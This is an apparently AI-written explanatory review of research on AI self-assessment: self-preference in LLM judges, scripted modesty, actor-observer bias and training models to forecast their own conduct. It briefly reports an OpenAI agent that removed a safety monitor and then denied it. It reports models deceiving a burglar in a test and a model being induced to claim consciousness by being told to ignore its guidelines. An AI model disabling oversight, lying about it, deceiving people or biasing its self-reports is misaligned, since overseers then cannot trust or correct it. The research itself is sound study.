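Lindsey reserves the word "introspection" for access to current internal states, and prefers "self-modelling" for knowledge of how one would behave. When a model is unsure of a dose, its uncertainty may be present in its activations at that moment, where another part of the network could detect it. But the model's rate of correcting wrong doses, 60 in 100, is a fact about many conversations, and its current activations need not contain it. Similarly, you can feel hungry now, but you have to remember or keep count to know how often you snack after midnight.

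A chat model that has no memory of its other conversations can still learn its habits from a record in the prompt. It can also simulate a situation to predict how it would respond. This seems to work for the first few characters of a reply but would be much harder for a ten-turn conversation with an angry customer.

Training can also leave information about a habit in the weights. Lindsey cites an experiment by Plunkett and colleagues, who trained GPT-4o to make choices according to randomly generated priorities. The model could then report those priorities without seeing any of its choices. It did know its own habit, but the habit was simple and recently trained. Singh and colleagues note that the model may have been reporting stored knowledge without any monitoring.

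Opus 4.1's success with "bread" therefore doesn't support a forecast of 95 corrections in 100. Likewise, a model that forecasts its conduct badly may still notice its uncertainty about a particular dose. For the parent, "are you unsure about this dose?" at least concerns something that may be present in the network at that moment, while "can I rely on you for medicines?" concerns a record the model may never have seen.

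### Where a model's "I" comes from

The 95 may come from sentences that developers chose for training rather than from self-knowledge. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, traced such sentences through the training of two families of small open models. The first was Pythia, whose training text dates from before chat assistants were common. Of 42,500 passages that Pythia-410M wrote, 62 contained a first-person statement by an AI, and on inspection all 62 were accidental. When a prompt asked "Are you conscious?", the model continued the text as a human speaker, such as someone being interviewed.

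Šekrst also counted how often the phrase "as an AI language model" occurs at each stage of training. It never appears in the 383 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of Pythia's training text. In Dolma, a newer collection of pretraining text, it appears 0.28 times per billion tokens. In the dialogues that developers selected for fine-tuning OLMo 2, the other model family, it appears about 2,664 times per billion.

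The resulting self-descriptions are unstable. The finished one-billion-weight OLMo 2 denied being conscious in 23 of 25 replies to a plain question, but said it was conscious in 19 of 25 when told to ignore its guidelines. When asked to write a diary entry as itself, it described a human day 24 times out of 25. It spoke as an AI in 33.8% of its passages with the markers that show whose turn it is to speak, and in 5.2% without them.

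Šekrst concludes that a model's statements about itself are evidence about the training text, but not yet about the model's inner states. The people who choose between two candidate replies see only the text, so they would keep preferring the reply that promises to correct doses even if the model's real rate of correcting them fell from 95% to 40%. The argument applies equally to modest statements, so a trained "I don't have feelings" is no better evidence than a trained "I do". None of this research settles whether models have experiences, and Šekrst takes no position on that question.

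One reply is that people also learn their words for feelings from others, and we still accept that "my tooth hurts" can report a pain. Šekrst agrees that a learned sentence can be a real report if it changes when the state it describes changes. There is independent evidence that human reports do this, and Šekrst counts Lindsey's experiment as a narrow and unreliable example in a machine. But a correct answer isn't enough to show that a model's report depends on the state it describes. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) found that ordinary fine-tuning can teach a model to report an internal signal without relying on that signal.

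Post-training can script what a model says about itself and still make some of its reports more accurate. Training on preferred and rejected replies made Šekrst's smaller OLMo model less likely to call itself conscious. In a larger OLMo model, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* found that the same kind of training was the first stage after which the model could tell whether a concept had been planted.

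Šekrst's models have at most 1.4 billion weights, and the phrases are about consciousness and feelings. Nobody has published a similar count for "I would correct my mistake", so applying the argument to the 95 is plausible but untested.

### A character's opinion of itself

If Marks and colleagues are right that a chat model answers as a character called the Assistant, the 95 is what a conscientious assistant in a story would say about itself. As evidence that training selects a character, they cite models that expressed a wish to harm people after being fine-tuned to write insecure code. Models trained on practically the same code didn't express this wish when the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code. Writing it on request didn't suggest a malicious character.

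The theory is compatible with all four explanations, because a character can have an accurate opinion of itself, a flattering one, a loyalty to its name or a set of stock phrases. But under the theory, the 95 would be the Assistant's opinion rather than the network's. A novelist can write a vain character without being vain, and a gap could similarly be a trait of the Assistant without the network as a whole valuing anything.

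One experiment suggests that the Assistant's preferences affect text outside its own turns. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message in which a coin flip would decide between a task the model likes and one it dislikes. The model continued the user's text with the result that led to the liked task 88% of the time, and with the other result 1% of the time. Its base model produced the two results about equally often. Training in how to answer questions about oneself wouldn't explain this, since nobody had asked the Assistant anything. The finding is consistent with a preference that affects whatever the network writes. If a self–other gap worked the same way, rewording the question to avoid "you" might not remove it.

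Marks and colleagues also describe a possible mechanism outside the characters that switches between them to keep users engaged, though no single character has that aim. Training for engagement might favour characters that recommend themselves, and the bias would then belong to the switching mechanism. *LLMs roleplay characters*, a forum post about the theory, adds that most companies put almost no effort into making the Assistant a coherent character. They specify how it should behave and leave the network to infer what sort of person behaves that way. If so, two models could answer 95 for different reasons, and one model's answer could change whenever a prompt suggests a different sort of person.

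## Telling accurate self-assessment from scripted self-deprecation

A model that writes "I could be wrong about this dose" may be reporting a doubt or repeating a phrase. Testers can find out which by changing the facts. Accurate self-assessment changes with the evidence, so the model expresses more doubt about its wrong answers than its right ones, and rates itself higher when its record is better. Scripted self-deprecation is modest wording that a model has learned to use about itself whatever the facts are. A matched pair can easily miss the difference, because a script can remove the gap between how the model rates itself and how it rates others.

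### One hundred answers

In an invented example, a model answers 100 dosage questions, gets 80 right, and then marks each answer as reliable or unreliable. It marks 92 as reliable, of which 76 are right and 16 are wrong. A second model also gets 80 of 100 questions right, but the first model marks only 63 of the second model's 100 answers as reliable. The two sets of answers are equally good, so their quality can't justify any of the 29-point gap.

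The developer then trains the model to speak modestly about its own work. The model now endorses 52 of its right answers and 11 of its wrong ones. The total of 63 is the same as for the other model, so the gap is zero.

| | Right answers endorsed (of 80) | Wrong answers endorsed (of 20) | All endorsed | Correct verdicts (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 76 | 16 | 92 | 80 |
| With a modesty script | 52 | 11 | 63 | 61 |
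| Accurate model | 72 | 6 | 78 | 86 |

A verdict is correct if the model endorses a right answer or rejects a wrong one. By that count, the modest model is much worse than the boastful one. It no longer endorses 24 of the 76 right answers it used to endorse and 5 of the 16 wrong ones, a little under a third in both cases, as if it had picked them at random. An endorsed answer was right 83% of the time both before and after the training, so the parent gets fewer approved doses and the approved ones are no safer.

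An accurate model would endorse about 72 right answers and 6 wrong ones, both from its own answers and from the other model's. Its gap is also zero, but 92% of the answers it endorses are right. The original model endorsed 14 more of its own answers than an accurate model would and 15 fewer of the other model's, so making it accurate means correcting both errors. The modesty script didn't change how harshly the model judged the other model's answers, and made it judge its own just as harshly.

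### Sensitivity and threshold

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to analyse yes-or-no judgements, separates two reasons why a judge might endorse fewer answers. Suppose each answer looks more or less sound to the model. Right answers look sounder than wrong ones on average, but the two groups overlap. The model endorses every answer that looks sounder than some cut-off, called the response threshold. Sensitivity is the distance between the two groups, and it measures how well the model can tell right answers from wrong ones.

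If both groups follow bell curves with the same spread, sensitivity is

d′ = z(share of right answers endorsed) − z(share of wrong answers endorsed),

where z turns a share into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. The original model endorsed 95% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones, so its d′ is 1.64 − 0.84 = 0.80. With the modesty script, the shares are 65% and 55%, and d′ falls to 0.39 − 0.13 = 0.26. The accurate model, at 90% and 30%, has a d′ of about 1.8.

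A model can become stricter without losing sensitivity. If the original model had only raised its threshold until it endorsed 63 answers, it would have kept its d′ of 0.80 and endorsed about 55 right answers and 8 wrong ones. The answers it stopped endorsing would mostly have been the ones that looked weakest. The script's totals, 52 right and 11 wrong, are close enough to these that nobody would notice the difference by reading a few replies.

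A script that withdraws approval at random never does better than both the original model and a model that rejects every answer. This holds even when endorsing a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one, as when a wrong dose does more harm than an unnecessary call to a pharmacist. Suppose it does five times as much harm. The original model's total harm is then 16 × 5 + 4 = 84, and the modest model's is 11 × 5 + 28 = 83, but rejecting all 100 answers would bring the total down to 80. The conclusion is the same at any other ratio, because the script's total always falls between the other two. The accurate model's total is 6 × 5 + 8 = 38.

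A sample of 100 answers is too small to detect the damage from a modesty script. Only 20 of those answers are wrong, so the 15-point difference between the original model's two endorsement rates has a margin of error of about 18 points either way. The script reduces that difference to 10 points, and confirming the drop would take several thousand answers, so a developer can miss the harm for a long time. The accurate model's difference is 60 points, which is large enough to detect with 100 answers, so a developer who trains for accuracy can see success fairly quickly.

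### When a harsh self-rating is right

A model that scores itself lower than others score it isn't necessarily following a script, as an experiment by researchers at the payments company Visa shows. In *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had five models explain what makes some kinds of merchant riskier than others for a payment network. Betting sites, for example, see much more fraud than grocery stores. Each model then scored all five sets of explanations from 0 to 10, once with the models' names visible and once with labels such as "Expert 4". Twenty-six people from the payments industry also scored the explanations, without knowing which model had written them.

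The table compares each model's score for its own work with the average score that the other four models, or the experts, gave that work.

| Model | Score for its own work | Compared with the other models | Same, with names hidden | Compared with the experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 8.80 | −0.33 | −0.30 | −0.01 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.08 | −0.31 | −0.16 | +0.20 |
| Perplexity Sonar | 8.52 | +0.21 | +0.15 | +0.79 |
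| Grok 4 | 9.08 | +0.71 | +0.60 | +1.03 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.34 | +0.77 | +0.56 | +1.14 |

GPT-5.1 rated itself lower than its peers did, but its self-ratings almost exactly matched the experts' scores. The other models had been too generous to it. Across all combinations of judge and author, the scores models gave were 0.46 points higher than the experts'. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also rated itself lower than its peers did, but slightly higher than the experts did. Training either model to agree with its peers would have made its self-ratings less accurate.

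Comparing judges with their peers can also make a judge look harsh automatically. For any one text, the differences between each judge's score and the average of the other four add up to zero, so unless all five agree, at least one judge must score below the others' average.

GPT-5.1's low mark for itself doesn't look like scripted self-deprecation. A script triggered by the word "GPT" should have stopped working when the name was removed, but the mark hardly changed relative to the other judges' marks. GPT-5.1 also gave Claude's explanations 9.02, about 0.4 points below the other judges' average for them, so it was no harder on itself than on Claude. Removing the names halved Claude Sonnet 4.5's deviation, so some of that deviation may have been modesty triggered by the label.

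Each model in the study wrote only one set of explanations, so the scores can show whether a model rates its work too high or too low overall, but not whether it knows which parts are good. A model that got 80 of 100 dosage answers right could match its true average by endorsing any 80 at random. The instructions also seem to have told each judge to do ten scoring passes itself and report the mean, so the scores may not be averages of ten separate measurements.

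The experts aren't a perfect standard either. Wang and colleagues compared the risk levels the models assigned with four years of real transactions. The experts ranked GPT-5.1's explanations second, close behind Claude's, but its risk levels came fourth out of five, with a correlation of 0.56 with the transaction data, compared with 0.77 for Claude. Each correlation is based on about 15 kinds of merchant, so the order could be due to chance.

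### Changing the facts

An experimenter without a panel of experts can still check for scripted self-deprecation by creating situations in which the modest answer differs from the accurate one.

The simplest test uses a case where the model did better than the other agent. Both versions of the vignette might report that a pharmacist found 48 of the model's last 50 doses correct and 30 of the other assistant's. An accurate model rates itself clearly higher. A model that has learned to avoid ranking itself above anyone rates the two alike, or puts itself below. If the records were swapped, both the accurate model and the self-deprecating one would rate the other assistant higher, so the self-deprecating model would pass a test built only from the model's failures. The records should also state what caused each failure, because otherwise a model that blames itself for ambiguous failures could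 be mistaken for one that has read the record carefully.

Equally strong good and bad news about a model should also shift its self-assessment by the same amount if it judges itself accurately. There is a little evidence that training can make it easier to lower a model's self-assessment than to raise it. In *The Ratchet Effect*, Warzecha (2026) encouraged models either to deny having experiences or to feel free to claim them. In the two models with ordinary post-training, encouraging denial had a larger effect than encouraging claims, by a factor of about three in Llama 3.1 8B and about seven in Mistral 7B. A version of Llama with its safety training removed didn't show this asymmetry. This was a single-author pilot study with one small model as the control, and it tested claims about feelings, which nobody can check against a record. It would be easy to repeat the study using models' track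 records instead.

Testing a model on subjects its modesty training didn't cover can show whether its modesty matches its ability. Suppose the training used questions about medicine and law, and the experimenter then tests arithmetic, where the model is right 95% of the time, and Welsh grammar, where it is right 40% of the time. An accurate model endorses far more of its arithmetic answers. A model that repeats a script might endorse 63% of its answers in both subjects. It might also go back to overrating its answers as it did before training, if it learned modest phrases only for medicine and law. It is common knowledge that Welsh grammar is harder to find on the internet than arithmetic, so a model could rank the two subjects correctly from that alone. A harder test is whether it can identify its own wrong answers within each subject.

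False identity cues can reveal a bias hidden by a script. The model in the example may still prefer its own way of answering but have learned to reject about a third of any answers labeled "yours". These two habits cancel out when the labels are true. If the experimenter presents the model's own answers as another model's, the number it endorses should return to 92. If the other model's answers are labeled "yours", the number should fall well below 63. An accurate model endorses the same 72 right answers and 6 wrong ones under any label.

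The same test works with names. A model that has learned "Claude should be modest" may become boastful when told that it is Gemini. The answer's position in the conversation needs a separate check, because a model could speak modestly about "your answer" but, through ownership bias, still trust it more than the same answer in the user's message.

### When modest words change decisions

After a model says it often gets doses wrong, an experimenter can check how it handles the next dosing question. If it neither looks up the drug reference nor suggests a pharmacist, the admission was empty. But a change in behaviour doesn't prove that the self-assessment is accurate, because training can also make a model act on a low opinion of itself that is unrelated to its performance.

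*Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) draws on the psychiatrist Aaron Beck's theory, the basis of cognitive behavioural therapy. In this theory, a single belief such as "I am incapable" shapes how people react to events, what they notice and whether they try. The researchers had GPT-4o write short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus, from the viewpoint of someone with one of six beliefs: being worthless, unlovable or incapable, and the opposite of each. They then made six versions of each of ten open models, one per belief, training each version on about 343 reactions. Words that name a belief appeared in at most 1.2% of these reactions.

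The models then answered a questionnaire written by clinicians, which had 96 situations with six possible replies, one for each belief. Some questions were of kinds the training had not covered, such as how to explain an event or cope with it. On these, the models chose the reply matching the trained belief 14 to 24 percentage points more often than before, up from about 17%. Versions trained on neutral reactions to the same events showed no such shift.

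The belief also affected answers to factual questions unrelated to the training. Wu and colleagues tested three of the models on multiple-choice questions that invite common misconceptions, adding "I don't know" as an extra option. They took the questions that both the "incapable" and the "capable" version answered correctly without that option, and measured how much probability each version gave it once it was added.

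| Model | "Incapable" version | "Capable" version | Ratio | Difference | Difference on all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, run 1 | 9.8% | 3.1% | 3.2 | 6.7 points | 6.8 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B, run 2 | 12.1% | 4.4% | 2.7 | 7.7 points | 7.1 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B, run 3 | 12.9% | 3.7% | 3.5 | 9.2 points | 8.7 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.3% | 3.6% | 5.6 | 16.7 points | 15.8 points |
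| Gemma-4-E4B | 14.7% | 3.6% | 4.0 | 11.1 points | 11.9 points |

The "incapable" versions were therefore about three to six times as likely to say "I don't know" to questions they could answer. They hadn't lost knowledge, since without that option the two versions of each model got nearly the same number of questions right. The phrase can't explain the result either, because it appeared in only 4 of the 343 reactions written from the belief of being incapable.

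The last two columns show that this caution was indiscriminate. If the "incapable" versions had become better at noticing gaps in their knowledge, the difference should have been smaller on the questions they got right than on all questions. It was about the same, and in three of the five cases slightly larger. The modesty script in the invented example is indiscriminate too.

Other decisions changed too. When told that their answer to a mathematics problem was wrong, the "incapable" versions were 9 to 14 points more likely to stop than to try again. Llama's "incapable" versions also changed their answers more often when a user objected, by 11 to 47 points depending on the training run, but the other two models showed no such effect.

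The belief spread to judgements of other people. The models' questionnaire answers about Jordan, a person who appeared nowhere in the training, shifted nearly as much as their answers about themselves, with a difference of at most 2.4 points. A test that measured only the self–other gap could easily pass such a model, even though it had begun declining questions it could answer correctly. Wu and colleagues asked only about people, so ratings of "another AI" might shift differently.

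The comparison is with the "capable" versions, not the untrained models, so some of the difference may come from training that made the "capable" versions bolder. All three models are small. The training texts also express the settled pessimism of an unhappy person, in a setting where the model played an ordinary person talking to a counsellor. An assistant that learns to say "please check this dose" may learn something much milder. But the models kept 44 to 88% of the shift in the questionnaire outside that setting, with a standard assistant prompt or no system prompt.

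Reframing the training data helped only partly. When the same sentences appeared as examples on a therapy worksheet rather than as the model's own replies, the belief still spread about half as far. A developer who trains a model on a thousand humble replies could therefore also teach it the beliefs those replies express. Wu and colleagues recommend checking such data for the beliefs it expresses and testing the trained models on unrelated tasks.

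Prompting alone can produce the effect. In three of four models, a prompt that described the belief made "I don't know" more likely, and in two of them a single sentence raised it by 7 points or more. A company that adds a line about the assistant's incompetence to its system prompt to make its tone humbler may also make the assistant less useful.

### What the developers ask for

Anthropic's constitution for Claude describes the character the company wants the model to have. The January 2026 version says Claude should be calibrated, conveying neither more nor less confidence than it has. It also says Claude should take ownership of its mistakes and learn from them, without excessive anxiety or self-punishment. Scripted self-deprecation fails the calibration standard as clearly as boasting does, because it conveys less confidence than the evidence supports.

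OpenAI's counterpart to the constitution is the Model Spec, which it revised on 29 October 2026. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz sees it as a set of principles and rules for action, in contrast to the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue. One of the Model Spec's five values is honesty and transparency, which means the model should be truthful about what it knows, what it does and what it is uncertain about (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). Under a new section on human oversight, the model should make errors and risks visible (KIberblick, *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, 2026). It should also flag any evidence that it is misaligned (Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, 2026).

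An earlier version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gave wrong medication doses as an example of an error in carrying out a task, and listed expressing uncertainty among the ways to limit the damage. In August 2026 the company added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. Capabilities are facts about the model just as limits are, so a model that hides what it can do would also break this rule.

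The October revision also calls the model "GPT" where earlier versions said "the assistant". Models can associate facts with a name, as the model that learned about Pangolin did, so a GPT model might follow these rules less closely when a prompt calls it something else.

OpenAI says that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that, a week before the revision, the company disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it. A model with a modesty script could readily apologise for its dosage errors and still deny something like this, because the script affects how it speaks without giving it any memory of what it did.

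Both companies ask for accuracy, but a rater who sees one reply at a time can judge only whether the model sounds honest. Rewarding accuracy requires a set of both right and wrong answers, along with the model's verdict on each.

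## Whether training can close the gap

A developer who wants a model to judge itself as it judges others could reward equal verdicts on both halves of a matched pair, correct verdicts, or modest wording. With access to the model's internals, the developer could also reward similar activations for "you" and "another AI". Rewarding modest wording is the riskiest choice, because Wu and colleagues' "incapable" models often declined questions they could answer.

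Equality looks like the natural target, since a matched pair tests for it. But suppose the model judges two doses for the 12-kilogram child, each presented once as its own and once as another AI's:

| Dose | Verdict on "you" | Verdict on "another AI" |
|---|---|---|
| 180 mg (correct) | Unreliable | Unreliable |
| 360 mg (double the maximum) | Reliable | Reliable |

All four verdicts are wrong, but both pairs get the full reward for equality. A model could get that reward every time by calling every dose reliable without reading any of them.

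Rewarding correct verdicts removes this shortcut, because two correct verdicts on the same facts must match. But a model that is right 80% of the time may still make most of its mistakes in its own favour. This method also needs cases where somebody knows the correct verdict.

### Who gets the blame for an ambiguous failure

In *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to train a model to explain its own failures the way it explains those of others. They first built a benchmark of 200 short records of failed tasks in ten fields, such as coding, translation and customer service. In one record, someone asks an agent to "clean up" some code, and the agent deletes functions that looked unused. The fault could lie with the request for being too vague or with the agent for not asking what it meant. GPT-5.1 wrote the records, with instructions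 to leave the cause of each failure open. The request comes from a human user in half of the records and from another AI agent in the other half.

Each model judged every record twice, once as the agent that had done the work and once as a reviewer of another agent's work. Each time, it chose between an internal cause (the agent's own error) and an external one (such as a vague request). The table shows how many verdicts per 100 records flipped between the two roles. A flip is "excusing" if the model blames circumstances when it is the agent and blames the agent when it is the reviewer. Jones and Nisbett proposed that people do the same.

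| Model | Human request: all flips | Human request: excusing | AI request: all flips | AI request: excusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 6 | 5 | 26 | 23 |
| GPT-5 | 23 | 22 | 33 | 23 |
| GPT-5-mini | 18 | 17 | 28 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15 | 13 | 39 | 31 |
| QwQ-32B | 21 | 18 | 29 | 25 |
| Qwen3-4B | 33 | 29 | 32 | 29 |

If the flips were only random variation, about half would be excusing. Most are excusing, so the role clearly affected the verdict. But the roles differ in more than identity. A reviewer's job is to find faults, and the models had done none of the work in either version, so playing a role may be enough to explain the effect.

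GPT-5.1 flipped its verdict in only six of the 100 records with human requests, but this is weak evidence of fairness. It blamed the agent from both positions in the other 94, and a judge that nearly always gives the same verdict has little opportunity to flip. When the request came from another AI, it blamed the agent both times in only 42 records and flipped in 26. Its consistency on human requests therefore seems to come from a habit of siding with human users, which a reward for equal verdicts would have reinforced. Nobody can say how many of the 94 verdicts were wrong, because the records have no established cause.

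### Training on failures with a known cause

For training, Li and colleagues switched to tasks where they could establish the cause of a failure. In each task, a search collects evidence and an agent then uses it to answer a question. They label a failure external if the search missed something essential, and internal if the evidence was complete but the answer was still wrong. A third label covers correct answers. In the paracetamol case, these labels would distinguish an assistant that received the wrong page of the drug reference from one that had the right page and multiplied incorrectly. The team built one set of tasks from FinQA, a collection of questions about financial reports, and another from Spider, where the agent turns questions into database queries.

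GPT-5.1 then wrote two worked examples for every question. One starts as a defensive agent that blames its materials, and the other as a harsh reviewer that blames the agent. Both go on to check the evidence and must reach the same correct attribution. A small open model, Qwen3-4B, first learned to imitate these examples. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for following the three-step format, for the correct attribution and for the correct answer, with weights of 1, 2 and 4. The reward did not include agreement between the roles itself, so the experiment tests the effect of rewarding correct verdicts.

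The table compares the full training with weaker versions. All figures are percentages.

| Version of Qwen3-4B | FinQA: correct attributions | FinQA: excusing flips | Spider: correct attributions | Spider: excusing flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, prompted in both roles | 50.0 | 22.7 | 35.4 | 22.2 |
| Untrained, with a three-step prompt | 57.6 | 14.1 | 45.8 | 15.6 |
| Worked examples only | 67.7 | 12.4 | 61.2 | 10.6 |
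| Full training | 71.2 | 5.4 | 61.4 | 10.2 |
| Full training, no reward for attribution | 65.5 | 16.8 | 56.3 | 27.2 |
| Full training, no reward for the answer | 68.2 | 15.9 | 58.3 | 22.8 |

On FinQA, excusing flips fell by three quarters and attributions became much more accurate. The score for the model's answers also rose, from 62.5 to 72.1. This is good evidence that a developer can shrink this kind of gap without simply teaching the model to blame itself.

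The Spider result is weaker. About 65% of the Spider test cases are labeled as correct answers, so a judge that always reported "no failure" would be right more often than the trained model and would never change its verdict. On FinQA, the most common label covers only 42% of the cases, so a judge that always gave the same verdict would be right far less often than the trained model, which reached 71.2%.

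The trained model still changed its verdict between the roles in 12.4% of FinQA cases and 21.9% of Spider cases. More than half of these flips were not excusing ones.

In the version trained without a reward for attribution, excusing flips on Spider rose to 27.2%, more than before any training, even though the model was still rewarded for correct answers. Getting better at a task evidently doesn't make a model fairer about its failures. Removing the reward for the answer also brought the excuses back, which is harder to explain because that version was still rewarded for correct attributions.

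The labels use a questionable standard. They count the cause of a failure as external whenever the search misses the necessary evidence, whatever the agent does next. An assistant that receives the wrong page and invents a dose would be blameless under this standard, but a parent would expect it to say that the page was wrong. A model could learn to apply the standard equally to itself and others and still be too lenient about dishonesty.

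Li and colleagues also used the 200 ambiguous records to test the model they had trained on financial questions. In the half with requests from other AI agents, it made 11 excusing flips, compared with 29 for the untrained model. In the half with human requests, it blamed the agent less often than any other model tested. The team interprets this as the model judging by the evidence instead of favouring the user. But the causes in these records are unknown, so the result would fit equally well if the model had become more lenient towards agents in general.

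The training partly passes the test for scripted self-deprecation. A model that had only learned to blame itself would misjudge the cases with missing evidence, which would lower its accuracy. But the published accuracy combines all three labels, so a moderate tendency towards self-blame could go unnoticed. The worked examples also open with complaints about the materials or contempt for the agent, which are then retracted. Wu and colleagues found that models can absorb the beliefs behind such sentences, and Li and colleagues did not test for this.

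### Teaching a model its own record

An obvious remedy for a model that overrates its future conduct is to train it on its real record. Blandfort and Pawar tried this with four open models, using yes-or-no questions that cover 151 kinds of behaviour. In each training example, the model saw several questions about one kind of behaviour and had to predict how many of 100 such questions it would answer with yes. The correct answer was its own measured rate.

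The test used 40 kinds of behaviour left out of the training. For each kind, some questions are worded so that "yes" endorses the behaviour and others so that "no" does. The models had to predict how much more often they endorse the behaviour when that means saying "yes" than when it means saying "no". The table gives the correlations between the predicted and actual differences. The last column shows how much the training itself changed the models' behaviour, where 0.10 is ten percentage points.

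| Model | Before training | After, compared with new behaviour | After, compared with old behaviour | Change in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.46 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.27 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.17 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.04 |

All four models became better at predicting their own behavior, but the training also changed that behavior. For example, suppose a model corrects its wrong doses in 60 of 100 conversations but predicts it will do so in 95.

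1. The developer measures the 60 and trains the model to forecast 60.
2. The same weights produce the forecasts and the conduct, so the training affects both. Suppose that every five points off the forecast take one point off the conduct. The forecast has fallen by 35, so corrections fall by 7, to 53.
3. The forecast of 60 is now 7 too high, because it describes the model as it was before training.
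4. The developer returns to the original model and trains it to forecast 53. That is 42 points below the original 95, so corrections fall by 8.4, to 51.6, and the forecast is only 1.4 too high.

A third round would reduce the error to about 0.3, and with further rounds the forecast and the correction rate would both settle at about 51. The model would then predict its own conduct accurately, but it would leave more wrong doses uncorrected than it did at the start. If conduct moved as far as the forecast, the first round would bring corrections down to 25 and the second to zero. Conduct could also move the other way or hardly move at all. Blandfort and Pawar ran only one round per model, so nobody knows whether the values settle in practice. A developer who runs repeated rounds should track conduct as well as forecast accuracy.

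The two researchers say that the trained Llama's predictions partly reflect its behaviour before training, which changed more than that of any other model. Their correlations fit this poorly, since Llama's predictions matched its new behaviour better than its old behaviour. Only Qwen's predictions matched its old behaviour clearly better. Training may have shifted Llama's predictions along with its behaviour.

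The models learned only a narrow skill. Their forecasts of sycophancy and exam accuracy did not consistently improve. Forecasts of demographic bias improved in all four models, but partly because the training made the models more alike. On this test, Gemma's correlation rose by 0.41, while the correlation for a method that uses only other models' behaviour rose by 0.12.

Training on single replies, as Binder and colleagues had done, had an equally narrow effect. Llama's accuracy at predicting features of its next reply rose from 46% to 74%, but the average correlation between its forecasts and its conduct only went from 0.18 to 0.19. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that training can connect a model's answer to information already in its activations, such as what its next reply will be. For a rate across many conversations, they suggest, training can only teach the model a number for one kind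 of question, and that number doesn't help it answer another kind.

After the training, the researchers tracked the models' predictions about themselves but not about "capable AI agents", so the training's effect on the 15-point difference between the two is unknown.

### Changing the activations

Researchers can also alter a model's activations while it judges, without changing its weights. *Breaking the Mirror* (Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) did this with Llama-3.1-8B, which compared its own news summaries with GPT-3.5's. A panel of three other models decided which summary was better. The researchers recorded Llama's activations when it wrongly chose its own summary and when it chose fairly, and averaged the difference. They then added this average, called a steering vector, to the activations during later comparisons. They also found a vector by optimisation, adjusting it step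 by step until Llama chose the other summary.

The table shows how many of Llama's original choices each method changed. A good method would change most of the unjustified choices and few of the others.

| Method | Own summary, unjustified | Own summary, justified | Other summary, justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged vector, authors labelled | 97% | 93% | 20% |
| Optimised vector, authors hidden | 97% | 47% | 50% |
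| Fine-tuning on the panel's choices | 49% | 11% | 8% |

The averaged vector made Llama reject its own summaries whether or not they were better, as a modesty script would. If each group contained 100 comparisons, it would correct 97 wrong choices and spoil 113 right ones. The optimised vector would correct 97 and spoil 97. Fine-tuning has the weakest result in the first column, but it would correct 49 and spoil only 19. It was also the only one of the three methods that rewarded correct verdicts in all three groups.

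Even the 97% is doubtful. When people checked the panel's decisions, they agreed with it in 85% of the cases where it endorsed Llama's choice of its own summary, but in only 44% of the cases where it judged that choice unjustified. In most of the latter cases, people apparently agreed with Llama's choice, so "correcting" nearly all of them would have made its choices worse by human standards. Roytburg and Bozoukov, who worked on this study, later helped show that a judge's uncertainty explains most of what such methods count as self-preference.

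An earlier method tries to make a model process "you" and "somebody else" more alike. *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues, 2024) takes the idea from neuroscience, where some theories explain empathy by an overlap between how the brain represents oneself and others. The researchers gave models pairs of prompts about stealing an object and recommending a room. The prompts in each pair differed only in whether the thief was "you" or "Bob". They then fine-tuned the models to reduce the squared difference between the activations for the two prompts at one layer.

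To test the models, the team had a burglar called Bob ask which room held the valuable object, after telling the model that it wanted to steal the object itself. Pointing Bob to the other room counted as deception. An instruction to be honest changed almost nothing, but the fine-tuning had a large effect:

| Model | Deception before | Deception after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 74% | 17% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 9% |
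| CalmeRys-78B | 100% | 3% |

The two larger models lost between 0.4 and 0.5 points out of 10 on a test of general ability, while Mistral lost nothing. When a model and Bob had seen the same object in different places, the model could still say at least 95% of the time where Bob thought it was, so it hadn't merged the two perspectives. In a new story about a treasure hunt, the larger models stopped deceiving Bob entirely, but Mistral still deceived him almost every time.

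The training prompts closely resemble the main test, so the models may partly have learned to name the room with the valuable object. Carauleanu and colleagues also never asked the models to rate themselves. The method could plausibly bring ratings of "you" and "another AI" closer together, but nothing in it favours two correct ratings over two equally wrong ones. It might even make a model confuse its own record with another AI's, which would matter if one assistant had got 48 of 50 doses right and the other 30.

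### Changing the question or hiding the author

A company that uses a model as a judge may not be able to retrain it. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proposes changing the prompt instead. The judge compares two answers on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity and must pick a winner on each. The answer that wins on most of the five is chosen. This is meant to stop a general preference for one answer from deciding the whole comparison.

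The test for self-preference used pairs of answers that two other models had scored as practically equal. A judge's bias was how often it chose its own answer in both orders, minus how often it chose a given third-party answer in similar pairs. LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answers 74% of the time against a baseline of 43%, a bias of 31 percentage points.

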